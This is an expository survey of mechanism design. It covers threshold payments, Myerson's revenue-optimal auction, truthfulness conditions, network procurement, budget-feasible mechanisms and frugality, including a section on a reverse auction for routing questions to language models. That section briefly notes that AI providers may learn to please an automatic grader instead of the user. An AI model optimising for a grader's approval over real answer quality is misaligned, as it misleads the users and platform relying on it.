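Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), applied thresholds to auctions in which bidders want bundles of items. They assume that each bidder wants one particular bundle and places no value on anything less. Even then, finding the combination of bids with the greatest total value is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large auction.

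Their greedy auction ranks the bids by score, the amount offered divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle. It then goes down the list and accepts every bid that does not clash with one it has already accepted. The square root is a compromise between ranking by amount alone, which would let an offer of 1.01 for all *k* items beat *k* separate offers of 1, and ranking by amount per item, which would let an offer of 1.01 for one item beat an offer of *k* for everything.

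With the square root, the accepted bids are always worth at least 1/√k of the best possible total. This is because an accepted bid with score *r* for *s* items offers r√s and displaces at most *s* bids from the best combination, since those bids do not overlap. The displaced bids have scores of at most *r* and together cover at most *k* items, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they offer at most r√s·√k in total, which is √k times the accepted bid. Lehmann and colleagues also proved that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better fraction unless NP = ZPP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

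Suppose one bidder offers 5 for a single item and a rival offers 8 for four items including that one. The scores are 5/1 = 5 and 8/2 = 4, so the first bidder wins. It would have won with any bid above 4, so its threshold payment is 4 and it gains 1.

The VCG formula gives a different payment if the organiser applies it to the same rule. The rival would get its bundle, worth 8, if the first bidder were absent, but gets nothing when the first bidder is present. The formula therefore charges 8 to a bidder who values the item at 5. That bidder would do better to bid 3, lose, and pay nothing. The formula fails because the greedy rule does not maximise total value, which here would mean choosing the rival.

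The organiser can easily compute a winner's threshold. It finds the first rejected bid on the list that it would have accepted without the winner, then calculates how much the winner would have to offer to match that bid's score. If no such bid exists, the winner pays nothing. Bidders cannot gain by lying about their bundles either. Asking for extra items lowers a bidder's score and can only raise its threshold, while asking for fewer leaves it without the bundle it wants.

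### When the two payments are equal

The efficient rule is monotone for agents described by one number. When a winner raises its bid, the total value of every outcome in which it wins rises by the same amount and the other totals stay the same, so it still wins. The VCG payments make this rule truthful and charge losers nothing. The lemma allows only one set of payments with these properties, so the VCG payments equal the thresholds. The same holds for a buyer purchasing the cheapest path through a network, as long as each seller owns one link.

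The rule has to be efficient for all bids, not just for the bids it receives. In an example by Lehmann and colleagues, one bidder offers 20 for item *a*, another offers 15 for item *b* and a third offers 20 for both. The greedy rule accepts the two single-item bids, which is efficient. The VCG auction charges the first bidder 5, because the other bidders get a value of 15 when that bidder takes part and could get 20 otherwise. The greedy auction charges the first bidder nothing, because if that bidder dropped out, the bid of 15 for *b* would still rank above the bid for both items and block it.

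The organiser has to use threshold payments for any monotone rule that is not efficient, such as the greedy auction, the machine schedules and sales with a reserve price (a minimum below which the seller keeps the object).

### The auction that earns the most

A reserve price can raise a seller's revenue. Suppose a seller faces one bidder, whose value is at most *v* with probability F(v) and has density f(v). Lowering the price from *v* by a tiny amount ε brings in a new buyer with probability ε·f(v), and that buyer pays about *v*. But it also means giving up ε on the sales that would have happened anyway, which have probability 1 − F(v). Per new sale, the seller gains

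φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

A bidder's *virtual value* is lower than their actual value because serving a low type means charging the higher types less.

Myerson used the integral formula to show that, with many bidders, the average revenue of any truthful auction equals the average virtual value of the winner. The averages are taken over the bidders' possible values, and the result assumes that a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided that virtual value exceeds what the object is worth to the seller. If a bidder's virtual value rises with its real value, this rule is monotone and the winner pays its threshold.

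For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is positive when v is above 1/2. If the object is worth nothing to the seller, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, however many bidders there are. With one bidder, the seller earns 1/4 on average, and would earn nothing without the reserve. With two bidders, the reserve raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but the seller keeps the object a quarter of the time, even though both bidders want it.

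The auction that maximizes expected revenue can also pass over the highest bidder. If one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 2, their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. When their values are 0.8 and 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first bidder wins and pays its threshold of 0.7. Myerson explains that favouring the weaker bidder discourages the stronger one from understating a high value.

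For some distributions, the virtual value falls as the bid rises over part of the range, so selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value would break monotonicity. Myerson flattens the curve there, giving all bids in the flattened range equal priority.

The revenue formula implies that two auctions earn the same on average if they always sell to the same bidder and give nothing to a bidder with the lowest possible value. This explains Vickrey's finding that first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same average revenue when bidders are alike.

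A seller who misjudges the distribution of values loses revenue, but the auction remains truthful and individually rational, because the threshold payments are correct for any monotone rule. The claim that no auction earns more depends on the bidders' values being independent. In Myerson's counterexample, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and each thinks the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The seller makes anyone who reports 10 accept a side bet, which costs 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and pays 15 if the other reports 10. An honest low bidder breaks even on average, but a bidder who values the object at 100 and reports 10 expects to lose 15 on the bet, exactly the amount they would otherwise gain by lying. The seller can then collect the full value of the object, 70 on average. However, a low bidder must risk losing 30, and honesty is best only if the other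 bidder is honest.

Buyers face the same problem in reverse. A seller with cost c has a *virtual cost* of c + F(c)/f(c), which *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) describes as the actual cost plus an information rent. A buyer who accepts a slightly more expensive seller must also pay more to all the cheaper ones. If a seller's cost is uniform between 0 and 1, its virtual cost is 2c, so a buyer who values the job at 1 and faces a single seller should offer 1/2.

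Zhang studies buyers who cannot observe quality when they sign the contract, in settings where a low cost may mean a poor product. Suppose a product that costs *c* to make is worth 3c to the buyer and costs are again uniform. Subtracting the virtual cost leaves the buyer with 3c − 2c = c, so the buyer would like to choose the most expensive seller. Monotonicity rules that out, because all sellers would then exaggerate their costs. The best the buyer can do is offer a price of 1 and pick a seller at random. In less extreme cases, Zhang finds that the buyer should forbid bids in certain ranges, so that the sellers who would have bid there tie.

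### Agents who need more than one number

The greedy auction cannot be truthful under any payment rule when bidders want several different bundles. Lehmann and colleagues prove this with a version that ranks bids by amount per item. Red bids 10 for item *a*. Green wants either item *b* or, at a higher value, both items. If Green's value for *b* is below 10, the auction gives Green the pair when Green bids more than 20 for it, and only *b* otherwise. By the earlier argument, the prices of *b* and of the pair cannot depend on Green's own bids, so the difference between them is fixed. If Green values *b* at 9 and the pair at 21, Green gets the pair, so the difference must be at most 12. If Green values them at 0 and 19, Green gets only *b*, so the difference must be at least 19, which contradicts the first case.

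In general, suppose that an agent's valuation changes from V to V′ while the others' reports stay fixed, and that the rule switches from outcome *a* to outcome *a*′. Under a truthful rule,

V′(a′) − V′(a) ≥ V(a′) − V(a)

This condition is called *weak monotonicity*, and for agents described by one number it is equivalent to ordinary monotonicity. The proof is also the same, because the difference in price between the two outcomes must lie between the two sides of the inequality. In Green's case, the condition would require 12 ≥ 19, so it fails.

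However, weak monotonicity is not always enough. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which a single agent has three possible types.

| Type | Value of outcome 1 | Value of outcome 2 | Value of outcome 3 | Outcome the rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 55 | 70 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 85 | 2 |
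| Third | 0 | 40 | 75 | 3 |

Every pair of types satisfies the condition. But if outcome 1 is free, outcome 2 must cost at least 55, or the first type would claim to be the second. Outcome 3 must cost at least 25 more than outcome 2, or the second type would claim to be the third. Outcome 3 then costs at least 80, and the third type, who values it at 75, would rather claim to be the first.

Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that the right condition for every set of types is *cyclic monotonicity*. It applies to any number of types arranged in a circle. Each type's value for the next type's outcome is subtracted from its value for its own, and the sum of these differences must never be negative. The condition contains no prices because they cancel around the circle. In the example, the sum is (0 − 55) + (60 − 85) + (75 − 0) = −5, which violates the condition.

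Convex analysis connects this to the one-number lemma. An honest agent's gain is the highest of several amounts that each change linearly with the agent's type, so the gain is a convex function of the type and the outcome is its slope. When the type is a single number, a function is convex if its slope never falls, which is the lemma's monotonicity condition. When the type has several numbers, an outcome rule must be cyclically monotone to be the slope of a convex function. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives Rochet's theorem this way.

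Cyclic monotonicity is hard to check, but sometimes checking pairs of types is enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that it is enough when the agent could have any valuation consistent with a known ranking of some outcomes, such as a larger bundle being worth at least as much as a smaller one. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that it is enough whenever the set of types is convex, meaning that every mixture of two possible types is also possible. *Convex Choice* (2024) extends this to values that are nonlinear in the type, as long as the difference between any two outcomes' values only rises or only falls on the way from one type to another.

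Neither condition tells an organiser what the truthful rules look like. Kevin Roberts answered that question in 1979 for agents who may have any valuation whatever. If at least three outcomes are possible and the rule can choose each of them, a truthful rule must pick the outcome *a* that maximises

Σ λᵢvᵢ(a) − κ(a)

The weights λᵢ and the handicaps κ(a) are fixed in advance. A city choosing between a school, a park and an opera house could count some residents' values double and subtract a fixed amount from the opera house's total, but could do little else. The payments are a weighted version of VCG. Rules like the greedy auction are therefore possible only because of restrictions on what agents can want. Even limiting the size of the values can allow other rules. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give an example with two agents, three outcomes and values between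 0 and 1, in which a truthful rule does not have Roberts's form. They also prove that, even with such limits, a truthful rule that treats all outcomes alike must have Roberts's form without the handicaps.

### Bidders who want to hurt their rivals

The results so far assume that agents care only about their own gain. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) studies bidders who put their own gain first but, when their own gain is unaffected, prefer to reduce their rivals' gains. Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies prompted the study. The Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for a worse bundle, and Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us".

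Honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium of the second-price auction when bidders are spiteful. In the painting example, the collector who values it at 55 loses to the one who values it at 70, but could bid 69 to raise the winner's price to 69, and would still pay nothing if the others are honest. To prevent this, the winner's price must not depend on the losers' bids. Aradhye and colleagues prove that for a single object only one kind of auction is individually rational and keeps honesty an equilibrium among spiteful bidders. The seller fixes an order of bidders and a price for each beforehand, and the first bidder in that order whose bid exceeds their price gets the object at that price.

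These prices are thresholds in a stricter sense than Myerson's, because they don't depend on anyone's bid. But if the auction must also be efficient or treat all bidders alike, it can never sell. Offering the object to bidders in order treats them differently, and an early bidder may buy it when a later one values it more.

But the revenue loss can be small. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the seller does best by offering the object to one bidder at 5/8 and, if that bidder refuses, to the other at 1/2. This earns 25/64 on average, which is about 94% of what Myerson's auction earns from bidders without spite and more than the 1/3 from a second-price auction with no reserve.

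## Reverse auctions that pay winners their threshold

A buyer often needs several sellers at once. For example, to send a message across a network whose links have different owners, it has to hire every link on some route. The threshold rule extends to this case. The sellers report their costs, and the buyer chooses the cheapest set that does the job, pays each winner its threshold, and pays the losers nothing.

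For a winner *e* in the cheapest set *S*, the threshold is

pₑ = (cost of the cheapest set without *e*) − (cost of the other members of *S*)

A higher report from *e* adds the same amount to the cost of every set that contains *e*, so the buyer drops *e* only when *S* costs more than the cheapest set without *e*. The highest report at which *e* still wins is also its VCG payment, because the buyer chooses the efficient set.

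### Buying a path

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) applies the rule to finding the cheapest path between two points of a network, where each link is an agent with a private cost. The mechanism pays each winning link the cost of the cheapest path when that link's cost is set to infinity, minus the cost of the cheapest path when it is set to zero.

Suppose a path of three links costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the only alternative is a direct link that costs 10. Each winning link receives 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, the most it could have reported without making the path cost more than the direct link when the other two report 1. The buyer therefore pays 24. If all three had reported 8, their path would have cost 24 and the buyer would have taken the direct link.

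The path saves 10 − 3 = 7, and removing any one of its links would lose the whole saving. Each link therefore receives the full 7 on top of its cost, so the buyer pays the 7 three times. If one firm owned all three links, it would receive 10 in total.

### Buying a spanning tree

The payments are smaller when the buyer can replace each winner separately. Suppose a buyer wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, as cheaply as possible. The links AB, BC and CD cost 1 each, AC costs 10, AD costs 11 and BD costs 12. The three links that cost 1 form the *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest set that connects every town.

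| Winning link | Links that could replace it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AB | AC (10), AD (11) | 10 |
| BC | AC (10), AD (11), BD (12) | 10 |
| CD | AD (11), BD (12) | 11 |

Each winner receives the cost of its own cheapest replacement. Removing AB from the tree cuts A off from the other three towns, and only AC or AD can reconnect it. However the towns are split into two groups, the cheapest tree includes the cheapest link between them, so AB stays in the tree as long as its owner reports a cost below 10. Above 10, the buyer replaces AB with AC and keeps the other two links.

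The buyer pays 31 in total, while a tree built only from the losing links would cost 33. Cai proves in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory* that the payments for a spanning tree never exceed the cost of the cheapest tree that shares no link with it. Payments for a path have no such limit, as the next section explains. If the buyer replaces one winning link in a tree, the other winners are still useful, but removing one link from the path above makes the other two worthless.

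### A seller with no substitute

Nisan and Ronen assume that every link in the network can be bypassed. If no path avoided a particular link, its threshold would be infinite, because its owner could report any cost and still win.

The buyer can solve this by setting a reserve price, which here is the highest total cost it will accept. It treats buying nothing as an alternative that costs the reserve. Suppose the reserve is 15 and the three-link path above needs a fourth link, which costs 1 and has no substitute, to reach its destination. The fourth link's threshold is 15 − 3 = 12. The other three still receive 8 each, because the cheapest route without any one of them costs 10 + 1 = 11.

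The buyer now pays 36, more than twice the reserve, because the reserve limits the reported costs but not the payments. If the connection is worth 15 to the buyer, the purchase is efficient but the buyer loses 21. The trade between one seller and one buyer had the same kind of deficit.

To limit the bill, the buyer can set a maximum for each link. If the maximum is 3.75 and every link on this route reports that much or less, each link receives 3.75 and the buyer pays 15. The selection rule is still monotone, so reporting the true cost remains a dominant strategy. But the buyer loses the route if a single link costs 4, even when the others cost almost nothing.

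### Computing every threshold at once

A simple way to calculate the payments is to search for the cheapest path once with all the links, then once more for each winner with that winner's link removed. A winning path of 30 links takes 31 searches. Nisan and Ronen asked whether a faster method exists. *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths*, by Hershberger and Suri, gives one that takes about as long as a single search, for networks whose links cost the same in both directions.

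Suppose the winning path runs from X through P and Q to Y, and each of its links costs 1. The losing links XQ, PY and XY cost 4, 5 and 10. One search outward from X and another from Y give every point's distance to X and to Y. The cheapest route through a losing link costs the distance from X to the link's near end, plus the link's cost, plus the distance from its far end to Y.

| Losing link | Cheapest route through it | Winning links it bypasses |
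|---|---|---|
| XQ | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | XP, PQ |
| PY | 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 | PQ, QY |
| XY | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 | XP, PQ, QY |

If either XP or PQ is removed, the cheapest route costs 5, so each of these links receives 5 − 2 = 3. Without QY it costs 6, so QY receives 4. The buyer works along the winning path and keeps a sorted list of the losing links that bypass the current winning link. Each losing link enters and leaves the list once, so the method is fast. A point off the winning path is assigned to the place where its own cheapest route from X leaves that path.

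The method works only if the distances remain correct after the buyer removes a winning link PQ. Take a point *v* whose cheapest route from X crosses PQ. That route reaches Q before *v*, so *v* is closer to Q than to P. If the cheapest route from *v* to Y also crossed from P to Q, *v* would be closer to P, which is a contradiction. The route from *v* to Y therefore avoids PQ.

This argument fails if a link can cost more in one direction than in the other. Hershberger and Suri's paper also covered such directed networks, but they published an *Erratum to Vickrey Pricing and Shortest Paths* in 2002, and *A Simple Algorithm for the Directed Multiple Source Replacement Paths Problem* (Harada and Izumi, 2026) credits their method only for undirected networks. *Simplified and Faster Algorithms for the Directed Single/Dual-Failure Replacement Paths* (Harada and Terao, 2026) lists the problem for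 directed networks with arbitrary costs as about as hard as finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points. The problem is easier for spanning trees, where Nisan and Ronen note that existing algorithms find every link's replacement in little more time than it takes to read the network.

### Buying with a fixed budget

Many buyers have a fixed budget and want to get as much as they can for it. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) studies truthful rules that keep total payments, not just the sellers' costs, within the budget.

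Suppose a buyer has 12 to spend on identical tasks, and five sellers can each do one, at costs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. A buyer who knew these costs could hire the first four for 11. The buyer might accept sellers in order of reported cost, cheapest first, as long as the reported costs total no more than 12. This rule is monotone, but the four winners' thresholds are 5, 5, 5 and 6, so the buyer would have to pay 21.

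Given a budget *B*, Singer's rule sorts the costs so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … and hires the *k* cheapest sellers, where *k* is the largest number for which cₖ ≤ B/k.

| Number of sellers hired, k | k-th lowest cost | Equal share of the budget, 12/k | Does the cost fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 2.40 | No |

So the buyer hires three sellers. Each receives the smaller of B/k and the next seller's cost, min{4, 5} = 4, for a total of 12. If the buyer paid everyone the next seller's cost, as in a second-price auction, it would need 15.

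To prove that min{B/k, cₖ₊₁} is each winner's threshold, hold the other reports fixed and let one winner report *b*.

1. If *b* is at most both B/k and cₖ₊₁, the same *k* sellers are still the cheapest (with ties in the winner's favour), and all of them report at most B/k. The rule therefore hires at least *k* sellers, including this one.
2. If *b* is above B/k, the other *k* − 1 winners all report less than *b*. This seller can then win only if the rule hires at least *k* sellers, but in that case nobody who reports more than B/k can win.
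3. If *b* is above cₖ₊₁, at least *k* sellers report less than *b*, so this seller can win only if the rule hires some larger number *m* > *k*. All *m* of them would then report at most B/m. They would also have done so before the winner raised its report, so the rule would have hired at least *m* sellers in the first place, which contradicts the choice of *k*.

The buyer never spends more than k × B/k = B, and no winner makes a loss, because its cost is at most cₖ.

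The second limit matters when the next seller is only slightly more expensive. With costs of 1, 2, 3.20 and 3.50, the rule hires three sellers and pays them 3.50 each. If it paid them 4 each, the fourth seller could claim a cost of 3, take the third seller's place and gain 0.50.

The rule always hires at least half as many sellers as a buyer who knew the costs could. Suppose that buyer could hire ℓ sellers, and let *m* be half of ℓ, rounded up. At least *m* of the ℓ sellers cost cₘ or more, and those *m* together cost at most *B*. So cₘ is at most B/m, and the rule hires at least *m* sellers.

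No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more. Suppose the budget is 12 and two sellers cost 7 each. A rule with any guarantee must hire one of them. If that seller's cost were 4 instead, it would still win, and the buyer would have to pay its threshold, which is at least 7. The buyer would have at most 5 left and could not hire the other seller, although the two cost only 11 together.

### When a budget cannot work

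When a buyer needs every member of a team, a rule that stays within a budget can't guarantee even half the best result. In Singer's example, a buyer wants wine and needs a corkscrew to open any of the bottles. A rule that guarantees some fraction of the best result must buy the corkscrew whenever its owner reports a cost below the budget. The owner's threshold is therefore the whole budget, and paying it leaves nothing for wine.

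The same problem rules out buying a path or a spanning tree on a budget. Suppose the three links in the earlier example still cost 1 each, the rival link costs 13, and the budget is 12. A rule with any guarantee must buy the three-link path, because it is the only one the buyer can afford. If one link's cost rose to 10, the path would cost exactly 12, and the rule would still have to buy it. Each link's threshold is therefore at least 10, so the three payments total at least 30, which exceeds the budget. Singer proves that no truthful, budget-feasible rule has any guarantee for problems where every acceptable set has more than one member.

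### The best guarantees

Budgets work better when sellers can substitute for one another. If each seller has a fixed value to the buyer, the buyer can rank sellers by value per unit of reported cost and hire down the list as long as each seller's cost is at most its share of the budget. The budget is shared in proportion to value among the sellers hired so far, counting that seller. Each winner's threshold payment is at most its share once hiring ends, so total payments stay within the budget.

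This rule can still miss one very valuable seller who would use up most of the budget, so later rules combine the ranking with other steps. *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanism that first discards sellers with a low value per unit of cost, then offers the rest take-it-or-leave-it prices. A winner who passes the first stage cannot influence where that stage stops, so the two-stage mechanism is truthful. If the prices are suitably randomized, the buyer gets on average at least half the value it could get if it knew the costs.

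Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010) had already proved in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* that no truthful rule can guarantee more than half, and that deterministic ones cannot guarantee more than 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, so randomness improves the guarantee.

A seller's value may also depend on who else the buyer hires. It is *submodular* if an extra seller adds less the more sellers the buyer already has, as when advertisers reach overlapping audiences. It is *subadditive* if two groups together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, which is a weaker condition. *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) and *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) list the best guarantees for submodular values. For subadditive values, the best guarantee is from *An O(log log n)-approximate budget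 feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025). In the table, a factor of 3 means the buyer always gets at least a third of the value it could get if it knew the sellers' costs.

| Value of the sellers to the buyer | Best factor, deterministic rule | Best factor, randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount each | 3 | 2 |
| Submodular, and extra sellers never reduce the total | 4.45 | 4.3 |
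| Submodular, but extra sellers can reduce the total | 64 | about 12 |
| Subadditive, with *n* sellers | grows like log *n* / log log *n* | grows like log log *n* |

If each seller has a fixed value and a cost that is tiny compared with the budget, the factor falls to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and no rule can do better. Several of the rules for submodular values run as descending clock auctions, in which the buyer lowers its offers until it can afford all the remaining sellers.

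The guarantees are much weaker if sellers arrive one at a time in random order and the buyer must make each an immediate, final offer. Charalampopoulos and colleagues offer each seller a price proportional to the value it would add. The offers start low, rise in steps until the buyer has bought enough, and then drop back to the lowest level. For submodular values where extra sellers never reduce the total, the guaranteed factor is 1,046, at least 200 times better than the previous one.

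### When sellers misjudge their cost or quality

The rules so far assume that sellers know their own costs. A threshold payment covers the winner's reported cost, which may differ from the real one. If contractor A in the earlier tender reports 40 but the work turns out to cost 60, A still receives 55 and loses 5. The buyer has also passed over B, who could have done the work for 55.

A seller can also win the job by exaggerating quality, and the buyer finds out only afterwards. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a platform that sends each question to one of several language models. The IEMAS system described earlier predicts how well each agent will do, but here the providers make the predictions, on the grounds that they know their own models better.

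Suppose a good answer is worth *V* to the platform. Each provider reports its cost and the probability that the platform will accept its answer. The platform gives it a score of *V* times this probability minus the cost, and picks the highest score if it is above zero. Let *H* be the second-highest score, or zero if no other score is positive. After an automatic grader has judged the answer, the winner receives

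*V* − *H* if the grader accepts the answer, and −*H* if it does not.

Losers receive nothing. The minimum score of zero works as a reserve price, so even a provider with no rivals receives at most *V*.

In one of the paper's simulations, *V* is 20. The best provider has a cost of 13.80 and a 95% chance of success, for a score of 5.25 after rounding, and the runner-up scores 4.81. The winner receives 15.19 if the grader accepts its answer and pays the platform 4.81 if not. On average it gains 5.25 − 4.81 = 0.44, which is how much it adds to the total value.

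The payment must depend on the grader's verdict, because if it depended on the reported probability, every provider would claim 100%. A provider's report affects only whether it wins. A provider that wins gains its true score minus *H* on average, so the argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction applies to the score.

Chen, Xin and colleagues allow for two kinds of error. The grader may accept bad answers or reject good ones, and providers may misjudge what the grader will accept.

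- **Truthfulness:** The best report is the score a provider expects, given what it believes about the grader. This assumes that the rivals' scores tell it nothing more about its own chances. If they could change its estimate by at most δ, a false report gains it at most *V*δ on average.
- **Individual rationality:** An honest provider expects to gain or break even by its own estimate. It can still lose on a single question, because a rejected answer costs it *H* as well as the cost of producing the answer.
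- **The platform's gain:** On average the platform gains *H* plus *V* times the difference between the probability that the answer is good and the probability that the grader accepts it. If *H* stayed at 4.81 in the simulated example, a grader that accepted all of the winner's answers, although only 95% are good, would lower the platform's average gain by 1, to 3.81.
- **Efficiency:** If every provider's estimate is within *e* of the real probability that its answer is good, the total value falls short of the best possible by at most 2*Ve* on average.

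In the simulated example, the runner-up would win if it overestimated its chance of success by just over two percentage points, but the total value would fall by only 0.44. The paper assumes that providers know their costs, but an error about cost would distort the score in the same way. Underestimating the cost by 1 raises the score as much as overestimating the chance of success by five percentage points.

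Chen, Xin and colleagues also tested the auction on recorded answers from eleven language models of the GPT-4 generation to questions on reasoning, coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Small neural networks simulated the providers' predictions and the grader. On all six sets of questions, the auction gave better average quality across a range of costs than five routers that make their own predictions. The lead was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for coding, but only 0.0003 on one of the reasoning sets. The lead grew when the simulated providers could look up how their models had done on similar questions. The auction also lost the least value when another language model did part of the grading.

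The simulated providers always reported their estimates honestly, so these tests measure only how well the auction chooses models. The case for honest reporting rests on the proof, which does not cover a version in which providers never have to pay the platform. Chen, Xin and colleagues suggest that providers deposit money in advance to cover rejected answers. They also point out that every provider sees every question, including those it doesn't win, and that providers may learn to please the grader instead of the user.

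## How much more than cost the buyer pays

When a buyer needs every member of a team, threshold payments add up, as they did for the path whose three links cost 3 and received 24. Suppose the cheapest team *P* has *k* members, and the only alternative is a team *Q* that shares no members with it. VCG then pays each member of *P* its cost plus the whole gap between the two teams' costs, for a total of

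c(P) + k(c(Q) − c(P))

Two paths of ten links each connect the same two points, one costing 10 and the other 11. Each link on the cheaper path costs 1 and receives 2 under VCG, so the buyer pays 20. VCG pays each of the ten owners an extra 1, although the path's total price could have risen by only 1 before the other path became equally cheap.

Archer and Tardos (2002) showed in *Frugal path mechanisms* that VCG can pay on the order of *k* times the actual cost even when the rival path costs only a fraction ε more. By the formula above, VCG pays 1 + kε times the cost, so with 100 links and a rival that costs 10% more, the buyer pays eleven times the cost.

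Archer and Tardos proved that a buyer cannot avoid VCG's worst-case overpayment by favouring paths with few links, even though every extra link means another bonus. Their result covers every rule that gives each path a score, which rises with its links' bids, and buys the path with the lowest score. VCG is the case where the score is the sum of the bids.

### Every truthful rule can be forced to overpay

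Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, extended the result to all truthful rules that always buy a path. For some costs, any such rule must pay at least

c(P) + ½k(c(Q) − c(P))

where *k* is the number of links on the path that has fewer. For the two ten-link paths this is 10 + 5 = 15. The proof counts who wins in a set of close contests.

1. Let every link cost 1, except for one link on each path that costs 2. Both paths then cost 11. The expensive link can be any of ten on each path, which gives 100 possible contests.
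2. The rule must choose a loser in each contest. The 100 losses fall on twenty versions of the paths, ten of *P* and ten of *Q*, so at least one version loses five times or more. Suppose it is the version of *Q* whose first link costs 2. (If it is a version of *P*, swap the names.)
3. Keep that version of *Q* and let every link on *P* cost 1. *P* wins, because it won at least five times with one link costing 2, and under a monotone rule a winner that lowers its report still wins.
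4. Each of those five links could have reported 2 without losing, so its threshold is at least 2. The other five links receive at least their cost of 1. The buyer pays at least 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15.

With n₁ links on one path and n₂ on the other, some version loses at least n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) contests, which is at least half the smaller of n₁ and n₂. Randomising does not help if the rule is truthful for every outcome of the coin tosses, because the same count then applies to the average number of losses. Elkind and colleagues also extended the bound to any network containing two paths that share only their endpoints.

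The theorem does not cover a buyer who can walk away, for instance by setting a reserve price. It also shows only that the payment must be high for some costs, so a rule may still pay little for the costs that are likely to arise.

### What to compare the payment with

Judging a rule requires a benchmark for what the buyer should pay when teams compete. The winning team's cost is too strict a benchmark, since even a second-price tender with two contractors can pay the winner any multiple of its cost. Archer and Tardos used the cost of the cheapest team that shares no members with the winning one. A rule's *frugality ratio* is the largest ratio of its total payment to the benchmark over all possible costs.

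Sometimes no such team exists. Suppose a buyer wants to get from A to D, the links AB, BC and CD cost nothing, and the links AC and BD cost 1 each. The cheapest path is ABCD, and every other path shares a link with it. Still, no owner has a monopoly, because the buyer can avoid any single link by taking a path that costs 1. VCG therefore pays each of the three winners 1, or 3 in total, but there is no separate path whose cost can be compared with this total.

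*Beyond VCG*, by Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, proposed a benchmark that exists whenever no agent has a monopoly. It is based on where bids would settle if the buyer paid the winners their own bids. The losers bid their costs. The members of the cheapest team bid at least their costs, and none of them can ask for more without the buyer switching to a team that excludes it. The benchmark is the lowest total payment that meets these conditions.

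In the example, BC's owner can bid 1 while AB and CD bid nothing. No owner can then ask for more without losing the sale, so the benchmark is 1 and VCG pays three times as much. The bids could also settle at 1 each for AB and CD and nothing for BC, a total of 2. When the paths share no links, the benchmark is the cost of the second-cheapest path, which is 11 for the ten-link paths.

This benchmark can rise when competition increases. If someone builds a second free link between B and C, the owner of BC can no longer charge anything, so AB and CD must each bid 1. The benchmark rises from 1 to 2, while the VCG payment falls from 3 to 2. *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover* (Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, 2018) identified this problem and showed that the benchmark is NP-hard to compute. It proposed instead using the highest total at which bidding can settle, which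 is 2 both before and after the new link. For paths, the two benchmarks differ by at most a factor of two, but for other problems the factor can be nearly the number of agents.

### Where VCG hardly overpays

VCG's payments stay close to the benchmark when the buyer can replace winners one at a time, as with spanning trees. Talwar's *The Price of Truth* (2003) describes all the problems for which VCG never pays more than the first benchmark.

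With the newer benchmark, Karlin and colleagues found that the frugality ratio is 1 if and only if the possible teams form a *matroid* and no agent has a monopoly. In a matroid, the members that differ between any two teams can be paired so that replacing any one member of the first team with its partner still leaves a complete team. Spanning trees form a matroid, and so do the possible teams when a buyer hires any ten workers from a pool. In the earlier example with four towns, VCG's payments and the benchmark are both 31.

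The result also covers networks where the first benchmark fails. For example, when four towns are linked in a ring, any two spanning trees share links. Suppose three of the links are free and the fourth costs 1. The fourth link can replace any of the others, so the owners of the free links can each ask for 1. The result's benchmark is therefore 3, and VCG also pays 3.

### Weighting the bids

A buyer who needs a path can pay less than under VCG when the rival paths have different numbers of links. Suppose one path is a single link that costs 1 and the other has nine links that cost nothing. VCG buys the nine links and pays 1 for each, for a total of nine times the benchmark. The mechanism of Karlin and colleagues multiplies each path's total bid by the square root of its number of links and buys the path with the lower result. The nine links still win, but an owner who asks for more than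 1/3 would lose, so the buyer pays each owner 1/3, or 3 in total.

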